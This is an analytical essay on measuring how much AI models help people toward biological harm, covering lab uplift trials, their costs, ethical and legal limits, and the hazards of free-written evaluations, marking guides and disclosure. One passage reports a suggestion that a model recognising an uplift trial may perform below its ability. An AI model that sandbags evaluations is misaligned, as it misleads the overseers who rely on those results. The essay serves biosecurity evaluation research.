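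The length of a trial can raise or lower the measured benefit of AI. Participants could not try virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture. Half of the Internet-only group had done so with about eight days of the trial left, while half of the AI group had done so with just over three weeks left. In a short trial, AI can therefore produce extra successes just by saving time, and a longer trial might let the other group catch up. But if AI helps most with the late, difficult stages, a short trial could end before the benefit appears.

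The participants were also unrepresentative of the public. They could spare four hours every weekday for a summer, and those who took a nonverbal reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, against a population average of 100. People like this may manage better without AI than most novices would. But someone who seriously attempts this kind of work is unlikely to be average either. SecureBio expects people to dismiss even a well-run study if its participants don't match the attacker they have in mind.

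Measuring partial progress makes differences easier to detect because, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out, success rates on individual tasks and steps were closer to 50%. But the gain in power is modest. If AI's true effect on cell culture were the same as the trial observed, a trial of this size would find it significant only about half the time, and 90% power would take about 220 people per arm.

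Partial measures can also mislead, because researchers have to decide what counts as a step. Hong and colleagues report that the AI group led on 21 of 22 steps, while Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17. Rodriguez and colleagues found that people could pass the step for requesting the correct cloning materials by asking for several components at once. A model that encouraged people to ask for everything would score well on that step without making anyone more capable.

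### What a trial costs

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR's Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. Each participant was offered 39 sessions totaling 156 hours and attended 37 on average, so the trial produced about 22,600 hours of novice laboratory work at roughly $84 an hour.

Righetti compares this with the cost of two benchmarks, an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He concludes that money is less of an obstacle than people assume and that skilled staff are scarcer, especially people who can run operations well. The trial took a team of four more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit the participants.

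Righetti is right that a benchmark can cost more to build than a trial costs to run. SecureBio describes a "cost cliff" between benchmarks and adequate laboratory studies, and puts the upper end of benchmark costs at hundreds of thousands of dollars, but LAB-Bench cost far more than that.

When a new model comes out, a developer can rerun an existing benchmark cheaply, whereas a new trial needs another group of people and another eight weeks of laboratory work. Righetti replies that models beat most benchmarks within months, which makes the cost per year of useful life more comparable. This is a good point about benchmarks used to rule out danger, but a benchmark can still track progress after models outscore experts, as the Virology Capabilities Test does.

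Righetti also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, because once participants are in place it is easy to give them another model. That is true if the model is just added to the list they can choose from, but a trial in which people choose freely can't show how much each model helped. Measuring a new model separately would require another group of participants, which is expensive.

Recent pay rates give an idea of what a larger trial would cost. Active Site's *Humanities Research Fellow*, a recruitment notice for summer 2026, offered $26.25 an hour and a bonus of $230 to $2,400. At those rates, 156 hours of work costs at least $4,300 per person, excluding materials and laboratory space. Expanding the 2025 trial from 153 people to the 700 needed to detect a doubling would add at least $2.4 million in pay, bringing the total cost to more than $4 million. If every cost grew in proportion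 to the number of people, the total would be nearly $9 million.

Even $9 million is a small sum for a company that trains leading AI models, so for those companies Righetti's explanation is more convincing than SecureBio's. He may also be right that they could pool their money to pay for trials. The cost would be a serious obstacle for a nonprofit or university laboratory. Righetti has a reason to emphasize staff, because his post encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site. But a year's work by four people suggests that money alone would not have produced the trial much sooner.

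### A year of preparation for a decision made in weeks

Righetti says AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and deciding whether to release it. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks. Even with a trained team, an available laboratory and participants ready to start, the result would come too late to inform that decision.

Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Active Site gave the AI group two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, near the end. This kept the trial more current, but it also means the result applies to a changing mixture of models, most of them older than the newest available. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By November, Rodriguez and colleagues could show that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants.

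Righetti expects preparation to go faster now that researchers have done it once. The laboratory phase is harder to shorten, because fewer novices would finish if they had less time, and the lower success rates would require a larger trial. He would like trials about twice a year. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one a year, but not one for every model or even every generation of models.

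A positive result should stay useful for longer than a null one. As a reader of SecureBio's post noted, if one model gives people substantial help, its more capable successors presumably can too, and the question becomes whether their safeguards work. A null result, like that of the 2025 trial, is much weaker evidence about a model's successors.

### The trials of 2026

Active Site has already run a follow-up. MATS's research fellowship description, *Active Site*, mentions "a new 2026 novice uplift study" that will provide chat logs, weekly notebook entries, surveys and results for each task. One group worked from June 26 to August 21. Active Site's *Research Protocol Technician* advertised places in a second group, from September 24 to November 20. In both, novices worked alone for four hours a day, with or without AI, on tasks including cell culture and DNA assembly. Active Site had not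 published results from either group by early December.

The summer notice sought people with humanities degrees, while the autumn one accepted students and graduates from any field, provided they had little laboratory experience. In the 2025 trial, almost nine in ten participants came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If fewer people succeed without AI this time, the difference may come from their backgrounds rather than a change in the tasks. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 AI groups directly would be unreliable for the same reason, so the new Internet-only group is essential.

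Both notices told applicants that they would work alongside about 40 others, and both offered morning and afternoon shifts. So the total across the two notices could be about 80 people if the 40 covers both shifts, or about 160 if it covers only one. Either number would be far too small to detect a doubling from 6.6%, but a trial of about 160 could detect a rise from 6.6% to 25%, which would take only 66 people per arm.

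After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. If the Internet-only rate stayed at 6.6%, detecting an increase to 7% would take about 68,000 people per arm. These forecasts may be too low, because the forecasters had just learned that they had been too optimistic about AI and didn't yet have the evidence from Rodriguez and colleagues that bad advice had caused many of the cloning failures.

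Active Site is also studying people with more experience. Its *Synthetic Biology Associate* was a 16-week position, from March to July 2026, for people who could already carry out some standard laboratory techniques. They were to assemble genes with AI's help and manage their own time, strategy and budget. Its *Molecular Biology Associate* position offered 12 or 16 weeks of independent DNA assembly work between August and December, at $30 an hour plus a $2,000 bonus.

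These projects run longer than the novice trials, and the first involves people closer to those SecureBio worries about most, who could almost do the work already. But the first project's notice describes everyone as working with AI and mentions no comparison group, so the project may not be able to measure uplift.

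## The ethical and legal limits on laboratory trials

Active Site couldn't have asked novices to make a dangerous virus, even if it had had the money to recruit 700 of them and give them six months. A trial that more closely resembles an attack reveals more about whether AI would help an attacker, but it is also more likely to hurt someone or to train someone who later hurts others.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* lists five qualities of a good test procedure in order of importance, with safety first and resemblance to a real threat third. The procedure must use nothing hazardous, and a beginner's likely mistakes must not create a hazard. The Los Alamos team would reject even a task whose materials are harmless on their own but dangerous when combined, though the instructions never call for combining them.

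### Who bears the harm

A laboratory trial could do at least five kinds of harm, and participants can consent to only one of them on their own behalf:

| Possible harm | Who bears it | Does participants' consent cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or infection in the laboratory | Participants and staff | Yes, for participants who understand the danger |
| Accidental release | Families, neighbors and the wider public | No |
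| Dual-use skills that participants keep | Anyone a participant later harms | No |
| Access to models without safeguards | Anyone a participant harms with the answers | No |
| A published result that shows attackers what works | The public | No |

Even consent to the risk of injury is imperfect, because someone who has never worked in a laboratory will have trouble judging its dangers. Paying participants complicates consent further. The Los Alamos team considered using payment to imitate an attacker's motivation, but warned that the amount must not be coercive.

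The skills that participants keep are a small concern in a trial like Active Site's, because the iGEM contest alone involves thousands of students a year. But larger trials teach these skills to more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance cutoff of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with a two-sided test at that cutoff and 90% power would take about 680 people per arm, or nearly 1,400 novices in total.

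Active Site limited the danger of unfiltered models by letting participants use them only during sessions and on its own devices, with software recording their use. Participants could still remember answers or write them down.

### The safeguards in the Active Site trial

Advarra, an independent review board, approved the protocol and every change to it. Participants gave written consent, and the organizers told them they could withdraw without losing pay for time already spent. Everyone had to complete safety training, online and in person, before starting work.

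Participants worked in a laboratory at biosafety level 2 of 4, which is for material that poses a moderate hazard. Much of the trial's material was safer than that. The stand-in virus belonged to the lowest of four risk groups, and the human cells had tested negative for human pathogens.

Hong and colleagues also describe separating the tasks as a safety measure. The tasks used unrelated materials, so nobody built one product from start to finish. This protected the public but made the study somewhat less realistic.

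An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the trial's design, assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorized publication. Two of its ten members represented funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The assurance that funders did not control the design does not cover publication.

The Forum's members sell the models, so a finding of large uplift could have been expensive for them. It would also have been the most hazardous finding to publish, so a board could have cited safety as its reason for suppressing it, whatever its actual motive. There is no sign that this happened. The results came out with the analysis code, and 77 forecasters knew about the trial and would have noticed if the results had never appeared. But a null result gave the board little reason to suppress it, so its publication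 is only a weak test of the arrangement. Future trials could avoid the problem by keeping funders out of decisions about publication.

### What the law forbids

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, acquiring or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty has no list of forbidden organisms, so whether work is allowed depends on its purpose. Someone planning a realistic trial could argue that measuring a threat is protective. That argument might be plausible for a small defensive study by specialists, but it is much less so when the aim is to see whether untrained people can make a weapon, and other governments would have reason to doubt it.

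The treaty also bans weapons and means of delivery designed for hostile use, with no exception for peaceful purposes. A trial therefore could not include building a working weapon.

The treaty binds governments, which must prohibit the same conduct within their territory. In the United States, it is a crime to make or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that genuine research or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify.

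US rules are more specific for select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers severe threats. A laboratory must register before possessing one, and everyone with access needs government approval, which depends on an FBI security check. The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so stopping a trial just before participants make the virus wouldn't avoid them. A registered laboratory could in theory seek approval for 150 novices, but people who had passed an FBI check would be a poor sample of likely attackers.

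The newest US policy, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), restricts trials less than its title suggests. Issued in July to replace a 2024 policy, it bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that could seriously harm society and that is meant to make a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways or to re-create an extinct one, or has a substantial risk of doing so. The possible harms include information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information. Institutions that break the rules can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years.

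Having novices copy an existing pathogen would not clearly meet this definition, because the copy would be no more dangerous than the original. The main barrier would be the select-agent rules, which the policy leaves in force.

The policy also depends on federal money. Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may affect their eligibility for later funding and contracts. Active Site's trial had private grants. Stopping all such research would take new legislation, according to a footnote. The policy still allows purely computational work, such as testing models without a laboratory trial, unless it involves certain foreign entities.

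The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects flagged by the agency as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. Guidance was due within 120 days of the policy's release, by mid-November.

These laws rule out the most realistic trials, and none of them requires anyone to find out how much AI helps, so the trials they do permit are voluntary. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in September that no US government policy requires evaluations of AI models for biological risks (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*).

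### What an ethics board can judge

Review boards for research on people exist mainly to protect the participants. Under the US rule for federally funded studies, boards weigh the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This exclusion makes sense for most research, because a board shouldn't block a good study for fear of the laws that might follow, but it leaves out much of the harm an uplift trial could cause.

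A participant could use skills from the trial to harm a stranger years later. An ethics board could reasonably decide that this risk is outside its remit, because the stranger was never a subject of the research. Some boards might consider the risk anyway, but their approval is mainly evidence that the organizers treated participants properly, not that the trial was safe for everyone else.

Biosafety committees cover some of the remaining risk. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) calls them one of three pillars of oversight, alongside the boards for human subjects and for animals. NIH has proposed extending its biosafety rules from genetically engineered material to biohazards generally. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) says institutions would have to report any release that could endanger the community. Like the current rules, the new ones would apply only to institutions that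 NIH supports.

Active Site also had a biosafety committee, but such a committee has little reason to object to harmless materials in a suitable laboratory, even if participants are using unfiltered models and learning skills they could misuse. Neither kind of board has a clear duty to judge those risks. Active Site's advisory board filled part of the gap by assessing the ethical risks of publishing, but the organizers set it up voluntarily.

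A less careful organization might also skip ethics review. The Los Alamos team notes that studies without federal funding may not need it, but recommends it anyway to establish that the research is legitimate.

### What trials leave unmeasured

Because Active Site supplied the materials, its trial couldn't show whether AI would help someone acquire them. To test that realistically, researchers might have to send participants to buy controlled items from suppliers who hadn't agreed to take part. The trial also couldn't show how novices would handle a dangerous pathogen, which could infect them if they made a mistake.

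A trial that leaves out a stage can understate AI's overall effect. Suppose AI multiplies the chance of success in the laboratory by 1.42, the central estimate from Hong and colleagues for a typical task, and does the same for the chance of getting the materials. If the two stages are independent, AI roughly doubles the chance of completing both. If AI doesn't help with materials, the combined ratio stays at 1.42. A trial of the laboratory stage alone would give the same result in both cases.

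Malicious intent is harder still to reproduce, since researchers can't ethically recruit people who have it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute that Amazon tried. Participants with limited technical education received an imaginary attacker's life story, path to extremism and motives, and wrote attack plans in that role. Some used a search engine and others an AI model. One group wrote plans without the model and revised them with it the next day, which let the researchers separate help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological ones.

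Role-play can make participants consider the problems an attacker would face, but it can't make them want to succeed as much as a real attacker would. The Amazon study also ended with written plans, so nobody had to persist through weeks of failed laboratory work.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety (2026)* argues that findings about how AI helps with benign tasks don't readily carry over to malicious ones. If that is right, the same objection applies to trials that use harmless stand-ins. But it is stronger for planning than for bench work, because contamination kills cells whatever the person growing them intends.

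The model could also behave differently in a trial than it would for an attacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds (2026)* warns that a model that recognizes an uplift trial may perform below its ability, and suggests this as a possible reason for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results. A simpler explanation, at least for Anthropic's protocol-writing trials, is that biologists had one day less with that model than with Opus 4.5.

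### The missing trials with experts

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* recommends measuring uplift separately for people with different levels of expertise. Lone attackers may get useful information from AI and still be unable to carry out the work, while organized groups can pool their skills and equipment. States and similarly equipped groups may gain proportionally less because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more for them. There is precedent for concern about experts, since the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

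Nobody has published a trial like Active Site's with expert teams. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that only Anthropic currently runs uplift trials with experts, and that outsiders can't replicate them. Anthropic's trials with biologists ended with a written protocol.

One obstacle is that experts differ widely, since one researcher may have 20 years' experience and another only three. It would help to have each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, with half of them using AI first, and compare each person's two results. However, people who use AI first may apply what they learned from it to the second task, which would make the benefit look too small.

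Finding a suitable task for experts is harder. They can already carry out many harmless standard procedures, so AI may be unable to raise their success rate. A task that leaves room for improvement has to be difficult or new, and difficult new work in virology is more likely to produce hazardous knowledge. The participants would also be among the few people able to use that knowledge. Novice trials largely avoid this problem because even safe, routine work is hard for a novice. METR likewise says that studies of dual-use research with expert teams need more responsible oversight.

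### Whether to run trials anyway

The case for running trials has four premises:

1. Developers and governments will make decisions about these models with or without a trial.
2. Cheaper evidence can't tell them enough.
3. A trial's result could change their decisions.
4. A trial that is safe enough to run can still be informative.

Companies keep releasing models, so they can't postpone decisions about release and safeguards. Mistakes in either direction can hurt people who haven't consented to the risk. If developers underestimate how much AI helps with hazardous tasks, they may release a model with weak safeguards and expose the public to attacks. If they overestimate it, their filters may block scientists working on vaccines and treatments.

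There is also good evidence that cheaper methods aren't enough, since neither benchmark scores nor expert forecasts prepared people for the 2025 result.

A trial's size partly determines whether it could change a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a model would greatly help novices. Strict safeguards cause 10 units of harm to society, mostly by blocking research, while light safeguards cause none if the model is harmless and 100 if it isn't. Without a trial, strict safeguards are the better choice because light ones would cause 20 units of harm on average.

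Suppose researchers run a trial with 36% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A null result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 14%. The average loss under light safeguards would still be 14, so the developer should keep the strict ones whatever the trial finds. With 90% power, a null result lowers the chance to less than 3%, and light safeguards become the better choice. In this example, the weaker trial would put participants at risk without any chance of changing the decision. Active Site's trial also had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, but it was more useful than the example implies because it could also provide evidence against very large effects.

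The release decision must also be reversible. METR's Luca Righetti limits his proposal for regular trials to releases that a company can still adjust, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it controls. Once a developer has let anyone download a model, it cannot take the model back if a trial finds danger six months later.

People who oppose trials can make a case from premises of their own:

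1. A safe trial leaves out too much to settle the question.
2. People will mistake a null result for proof of safety.
3. Trials spread dangerous skills and produce findings that attackers can use.
4. Developers can apply strong safeguards as a precaution without waiting for a trial.

Safe trials leave out a lot, which weakens null results much more than positive ones. If AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at harmless laboratory work, that would be alarming, because work with dangerous pathogens requires much of the same skill. People may well read too much into a null result, as they can with a benchmark score, but organizers can reduce the problem by reporting which effects their trial could have missed.

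The claim that trials teach dangerous skills is weak for a novice trial with harmless tasks, because it adds very few people to the number universities already train. The claim is stronger for findings about exactly where AI helps, but developers need those findings to decide which kinds of help to restrict.

Precaution is the best argument against waiting for trials before making decisions. Righetti wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, partly because good ones take months to develop. But precaution doesn't determine how strict the safeguards should be or when developers can relax them. Righetti also notes that overly strict filters block legitimate scientific questions.

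On balance, novice trials with harmless tasks are well justified if they are large enough to affect a decision. There is little justification for using real pathogens, because much of the extra realism would come from the danger itself, and researchers can learn a great deal about laboratory skill without it.

Expert trials are a harder case, because they could reveal the most important uplift and also produce the most hazardous knowledge. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting designs now and government AI institutes to work with companies on them. A government laboratory could recruit scientists who already have security clearance and the relevant skills, so they would learn less from the trial that they could misuse. The laboratory could also keep the details secret, although outsiders would then have to take the result on trust.

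## Why letting a model write freely about hazardous tasks is itself a hazard

Testing a model without human participants doesn't require anyone to work in a laboratory or learn dangerous skills. But if evaluators ask the model to write out how to do something dangerous, the test may produce new instructions for doing it, along with an expert's record of which ones are correct.

### Why evaluators want written answers

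In free generation, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing among given options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that multiple choice measures a different skill, because the model only has to tell the right answer from wrong ones. It can sometimes do that by elimination. A person who wants help with an experiment gives the model no options, so it has to compose a long answer, put the steps in a workable order and correct its own mistakes.

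*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free-response questions on a harmless subject, using six models and one day's news. The models did 11% to 22% better on multiple choice, and the weaker models had larger gaps. They ranked the same in both formats, which suggests that multiple choice is good enough for comparing models but exaggerates what they can do. News answers are short, though, so the ranking might not hold for answers that run to several pages.

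An easy format can also hide progress. When OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test with a single correct option per question, o3 and o1 both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* contrasts this with SecureBio's recommended format, in which the model must pick every true statement. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that some test designers found questions that ask a model to select every true statement harder than open-ended ones, perhaps because a model that writes well can cover up gaps in its knowledge. The main advantage of a written answer is that it resembles the help a user would get.

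AISI built its long-form tasks because short questions don't test whether a model can plan, as Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain in *Long-Form Tasks*. A long-form task gives the model a goal and asks for complete instructions. A good answer runs to more than 3,000 tokens, about ten times as long as an answer to an ordinary test question, and would take an expert several hours to write. In some versions, a second copy of the model criticizes the draft and the first copy revises it.

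OpenAI has used written answers to test dangerous knowledge directly. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. Every model compared seemed able to assemble relevant information on all five. Demand for harder tests like these will probably grow, since Ellison, Lee and colleagues found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026) that many existing benchmark tasks are no longer informative.

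### Information hazards and attention hazards

Free generation is hazardous only when the subject is dangerous. OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* uses the same method on ordinary research problems, with graders marking the models' written answers against expert guides.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) counts true information that could do harm as a hazard even before it spreads, so a locked file can be one. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as those in a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a capable person to work out the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public.

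Publicly concentrating on a particular threat can be dangerous because an attacker has to find a method that works among many, and attention from experts narrows the search. For example, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological program.

A model's answer might contain only public facts and still save an attacker the work of finding and selecting them. This weakens the common objection that models can't reveal anything new because they learn from public text. How much the saved work matters depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that publishing easily discovered information does little harm if the only likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already. Concern about novice uplift is about the other case, in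 which there are many unsophisticated attackers who may not be able to make even an easy discovery alone.

### What the test leaves behind

A free-generation test on a hazardous subject produces four things that someone could steal or leak:

- **The prompts** show which problems experts think an attacker would need to solve. They are mostly an attention hazard.
- **The answers** may contain usable instructions, mixed with mistakes.
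- **The marking guide** lists what a correct answer contains.
- **The logs** record all of the above, plus the graders' comments.

The answers are less dangerous if the model is already public and has weak safeguards, because an attacker could generate similar ones. They are more dangerous if they came from a version without safeguards that the public can't use. Either way, a reader without expertise would have trouble telling the good answers from the bad, since novices in the written trials were poor judges of what models told them.

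The marking guide solves that problem for the reader, so it can be the most sensitive of the four items. If two of a model's ten answers would work, an attacker who chose one at random would have a 20% chance of picking a workable one, but an attacker with an accurate guide could check all ten and find both. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and a reader can use the guide to tell which parts of the answers are true.

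A good grading guide is also more complete than any single answer. In AISI's 10-point guides for long-form tasks, each score requires everything the lower scores require. A separate list gives each item one to four points, depending on its importance and difficulty. Experts also have to include every workable approach they can think of, because the grader will otherwise mark down a valid answer that isn't in the guide. This is careful test design, but for a weapon the resulting guide would amount to an expert-checked plan with the difficult parts marked.

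Lewis and colleagues explain why marking the difficult parts matters. If a harmful project needs several pieces of information, the hardest one to discover is the most hazardous, because it helps an attacker most in completing the project.

Repeated runs and gradings increase the amount of hazardous material in the logs. AISI usually runs each task ten times per model, and its long-form method grades each answer ten times, so one task and one model produce ten answers and 100 gradings. The AI grader reasons through the guide each time, so deleting the guide afterward wouldn't remove its contents from the logs.

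AISI has considered another variation, in which a critic model sees the guide and gives the tested model hints until it scores 10 out of 10. The number of hints needed would be a sensitive measure of ability. But every completed run would end with an answer that met the whole guide, so on a hazardous subject the test would produce a complete plan even if the tested model could not have written one alone.

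### Why the answers are hard to grade

Grading starts with deciding whether the model tried to answer. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe how AISI gives refusals their own grade and calculates accuracy both for all questions and for attempted ones. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40, it scores 40% on all questions and 67% on attempted ones. But the published grading instructions give the same grade to refusals on ethical grounds and refusals from lack of knowledge, so someone still has to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

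Long answers make it harder to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or is withholding it, because the model can answer most of a question and stay vague about the sensitive part. AISI's grader works up the scale and stops at the first level where a requirement is missing. An otherwise excellent answer could therefore score 2 out of 10 because of one omission, whether the model didn't know the item or withheld it. AISI's point list partly offsets this by giving credit for the rest of the answer.

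Using a version of the model without refusal training only partly helps. The STREAM standard notes that models with safeguards have sometimes outscored versions without them, possibly because the extra training that removes refusals also damages performance.

Expert graders are expensive and slow, so AISI has them grade a sample, typically 50 answers from each new system for each set of questions, and has an AI model grade the rest. Fewer people can grade answers on hazardous subjects, because graders must be both knowledgeable and trustworthy. OpenAI checked its AI grader for the five-stage threat questions against "a trusted biosecurity expert". A single expert can catch the AI grader's mistakes but can't show whether other experts would have agreed.

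Evaluators often measure agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. AISI typically gets 0.75 to 0.90 on its finished question sets, so its graders disagree 10% to 25% as much as they would by chance. That is good agreement, but those answers are only 100 to 400 words long.

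AISI had much more trouble with a long-form task in which models wrote instructions for harmless genetic engineering on petunias. The AI grader judged 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible. Experts then regraded a small sample of passing answers from several models and lowered more than 70% of the scores. If that rate held for o1-preview, and every reduction meant a fail, its success rate would drop to less than 26%.

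The disagreement came largely from the guide's requirement that answers name a specific component, which the AI grader applied more leniently than the experts did. Pencharz and colleagues weren't sure that naming the component affected the chance of success, so the experts' stricter grades weren't necessarily more accurate. They could discuss the problem publicly because the task was about petunias. If the task were dangerous, outsiders would see only the final score.

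Other results for AI graders are more encouraging. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports early signs that an AI grader matched experts in marking laboratory protocols, though the researchers wanted a more rigorous study. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI grader setups on four kinds of task, including biology. The simplest, one prompt with one marking guide, worked best. In several cases it was at least as accurate as human graders and cost less than a thousandth as much. But those humans were a small group of non-experts, who would be a poor standard for judging whether a difficult protocol works. Dev and colleagues advise checking any AI grader against experts in the field.

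An AI grader also needs access to the hazardous answer, either from the guide or from its training. OpenAI used a version of o1-preview without safeguards as a grader, presumably because the released version might have refused to grade. The evaluator then has two unrestricted models to protect. AISI sometimes uses graders from several model families to reduce bias, which on a hazardous task could mean sending the guide to several companies.

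Graders go out of date as well. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that a grader that marks weak models reliably may be unreliable for stronger ones. AISI's long-form grader sometimes credited answers with information they didn't contain, and it couldn't check facts.

The surest way to settle a dispute about a protocol is to try it, as AISI did with some of its protocols, but nobody can safely do that for a weapon. An answer that repeats an error in the experts' marking guide will get full marks, while a workable method that the experts missed will lose marks. As models overtake specialists, graders may reject workable methods more often, which would lead evaluators to underestimate the models they most need to measure.

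### Who should see what

Outside scientists could find many of these faults, but they would need to see the materials. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed dividing the information by who may see it:

| Audience | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general field and methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings and limitations; usually also the models tested, sample tasks and method of analysis |
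| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and interpretation, an outline of how testers improved the model's performance |
| Only those who need it to manage the risk, such as the developer and national security agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private datasets |

The Forum does not list marking guides separately. A marking guide for a hazardous task would presumably count as part of a private dataset, although the Forum allows some sharing of such datasets within trusted networks.

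Some of the tiers depend on the result. A report should normally name the models tested, for example, but not if that would point attackers to a model with a serious weakness. This is sensible in a single case, but if it becomes a general rule, readers will notice when the usual details are missing. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal something may infer that it is valuable. Developers could reduce the problem by deciding before the test what they will publish.

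The Forum also reports an argument that developers should be more open when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to be able to check the claim and an incapable model's answers should be fairly harmless. This is a good reason to publish the answers, but not the marking guide, which is equally dangerous whatever the model scores.

STREAM (August 2025) sets out 28 criteria for what a report should include about a chemical or biological benchmark, such as the number of questions, how experts wrote the marking guide, whether anyone checked the AI grader, and what score would rule a danger in or out. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The total measures how well the developer described the test, not whether the test was good or the model safe.

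Under the standard, a developer can publish a sample question and answer with the hazardous details blacked out, leaving enough to show how hard the task is. The developer can also give the full details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen them.

### How much developers disclosed in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted 23 criteria rather than STREAM's 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one developer, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports contained a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would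 have changed the developer's conclusion.

OpenAI described ProtocolQA, a harmless test, more fully than its hazardous written questions about biological threats. Its descriptions at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for the written questions. Anthropic included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether these tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

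The reviewers scored only three reports, all from one spring, and had to use judgment in doing so. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most, and it seemed to them that reporting had improved over time.

### Whether secrecy protects the public or the developer

Epoch AI suspects that information hazards do not fully explain the missing details. It points out that Anthropic published neither the marking guide for its weapons-planning trial nor the range of possible scores. Withholding the guide makes sense, but the range would not have helped an attacker, and readers needed it to interpret the trial's thresholds.

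Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out human scores that other researchers had already published. When the STREAM reviewers added them, they found that the model had beaten experts on three of six tests, although the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format. Omitting the scores did nothing to prevent a biological attack, and it made the results look less striking.

Like AI developers, companies in other industries have a motive to look safe. The STREAM paper cites Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show that companies can mislead the public when they control the evidence, but not that AI developers have done so. Developers write their reports under severe time pressure, so some of the gaps may be oversights. They may leave out other details to protect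 commercial secrets or to keep test questions out of future training data.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for the prompts, the guide and the best answers, because nobody can withdraw them once they are published. But secrecy has drawbacks even here. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new toxin in 2013 but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antidote existed. Withholding it made the toxin harder to misuse but also limited how many groups could work on an antidote. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the lack of an antidote, so the secrecy had helped prolong a mistaken alarm.

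A hidden marking guide could make a harmless model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. Publishing it would be reckless, so someone outside the company has to check it in private. STREAM's confirmation procedure is a reasonable way to arrange this, provided the outside body has the expertise to find faults and the freedom to say publicly that it found some. A statement that an institute received the files is worth very little by itself. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own assessment alongside the developer's, partly so that a company can't quote SecureBio's findings out of context.

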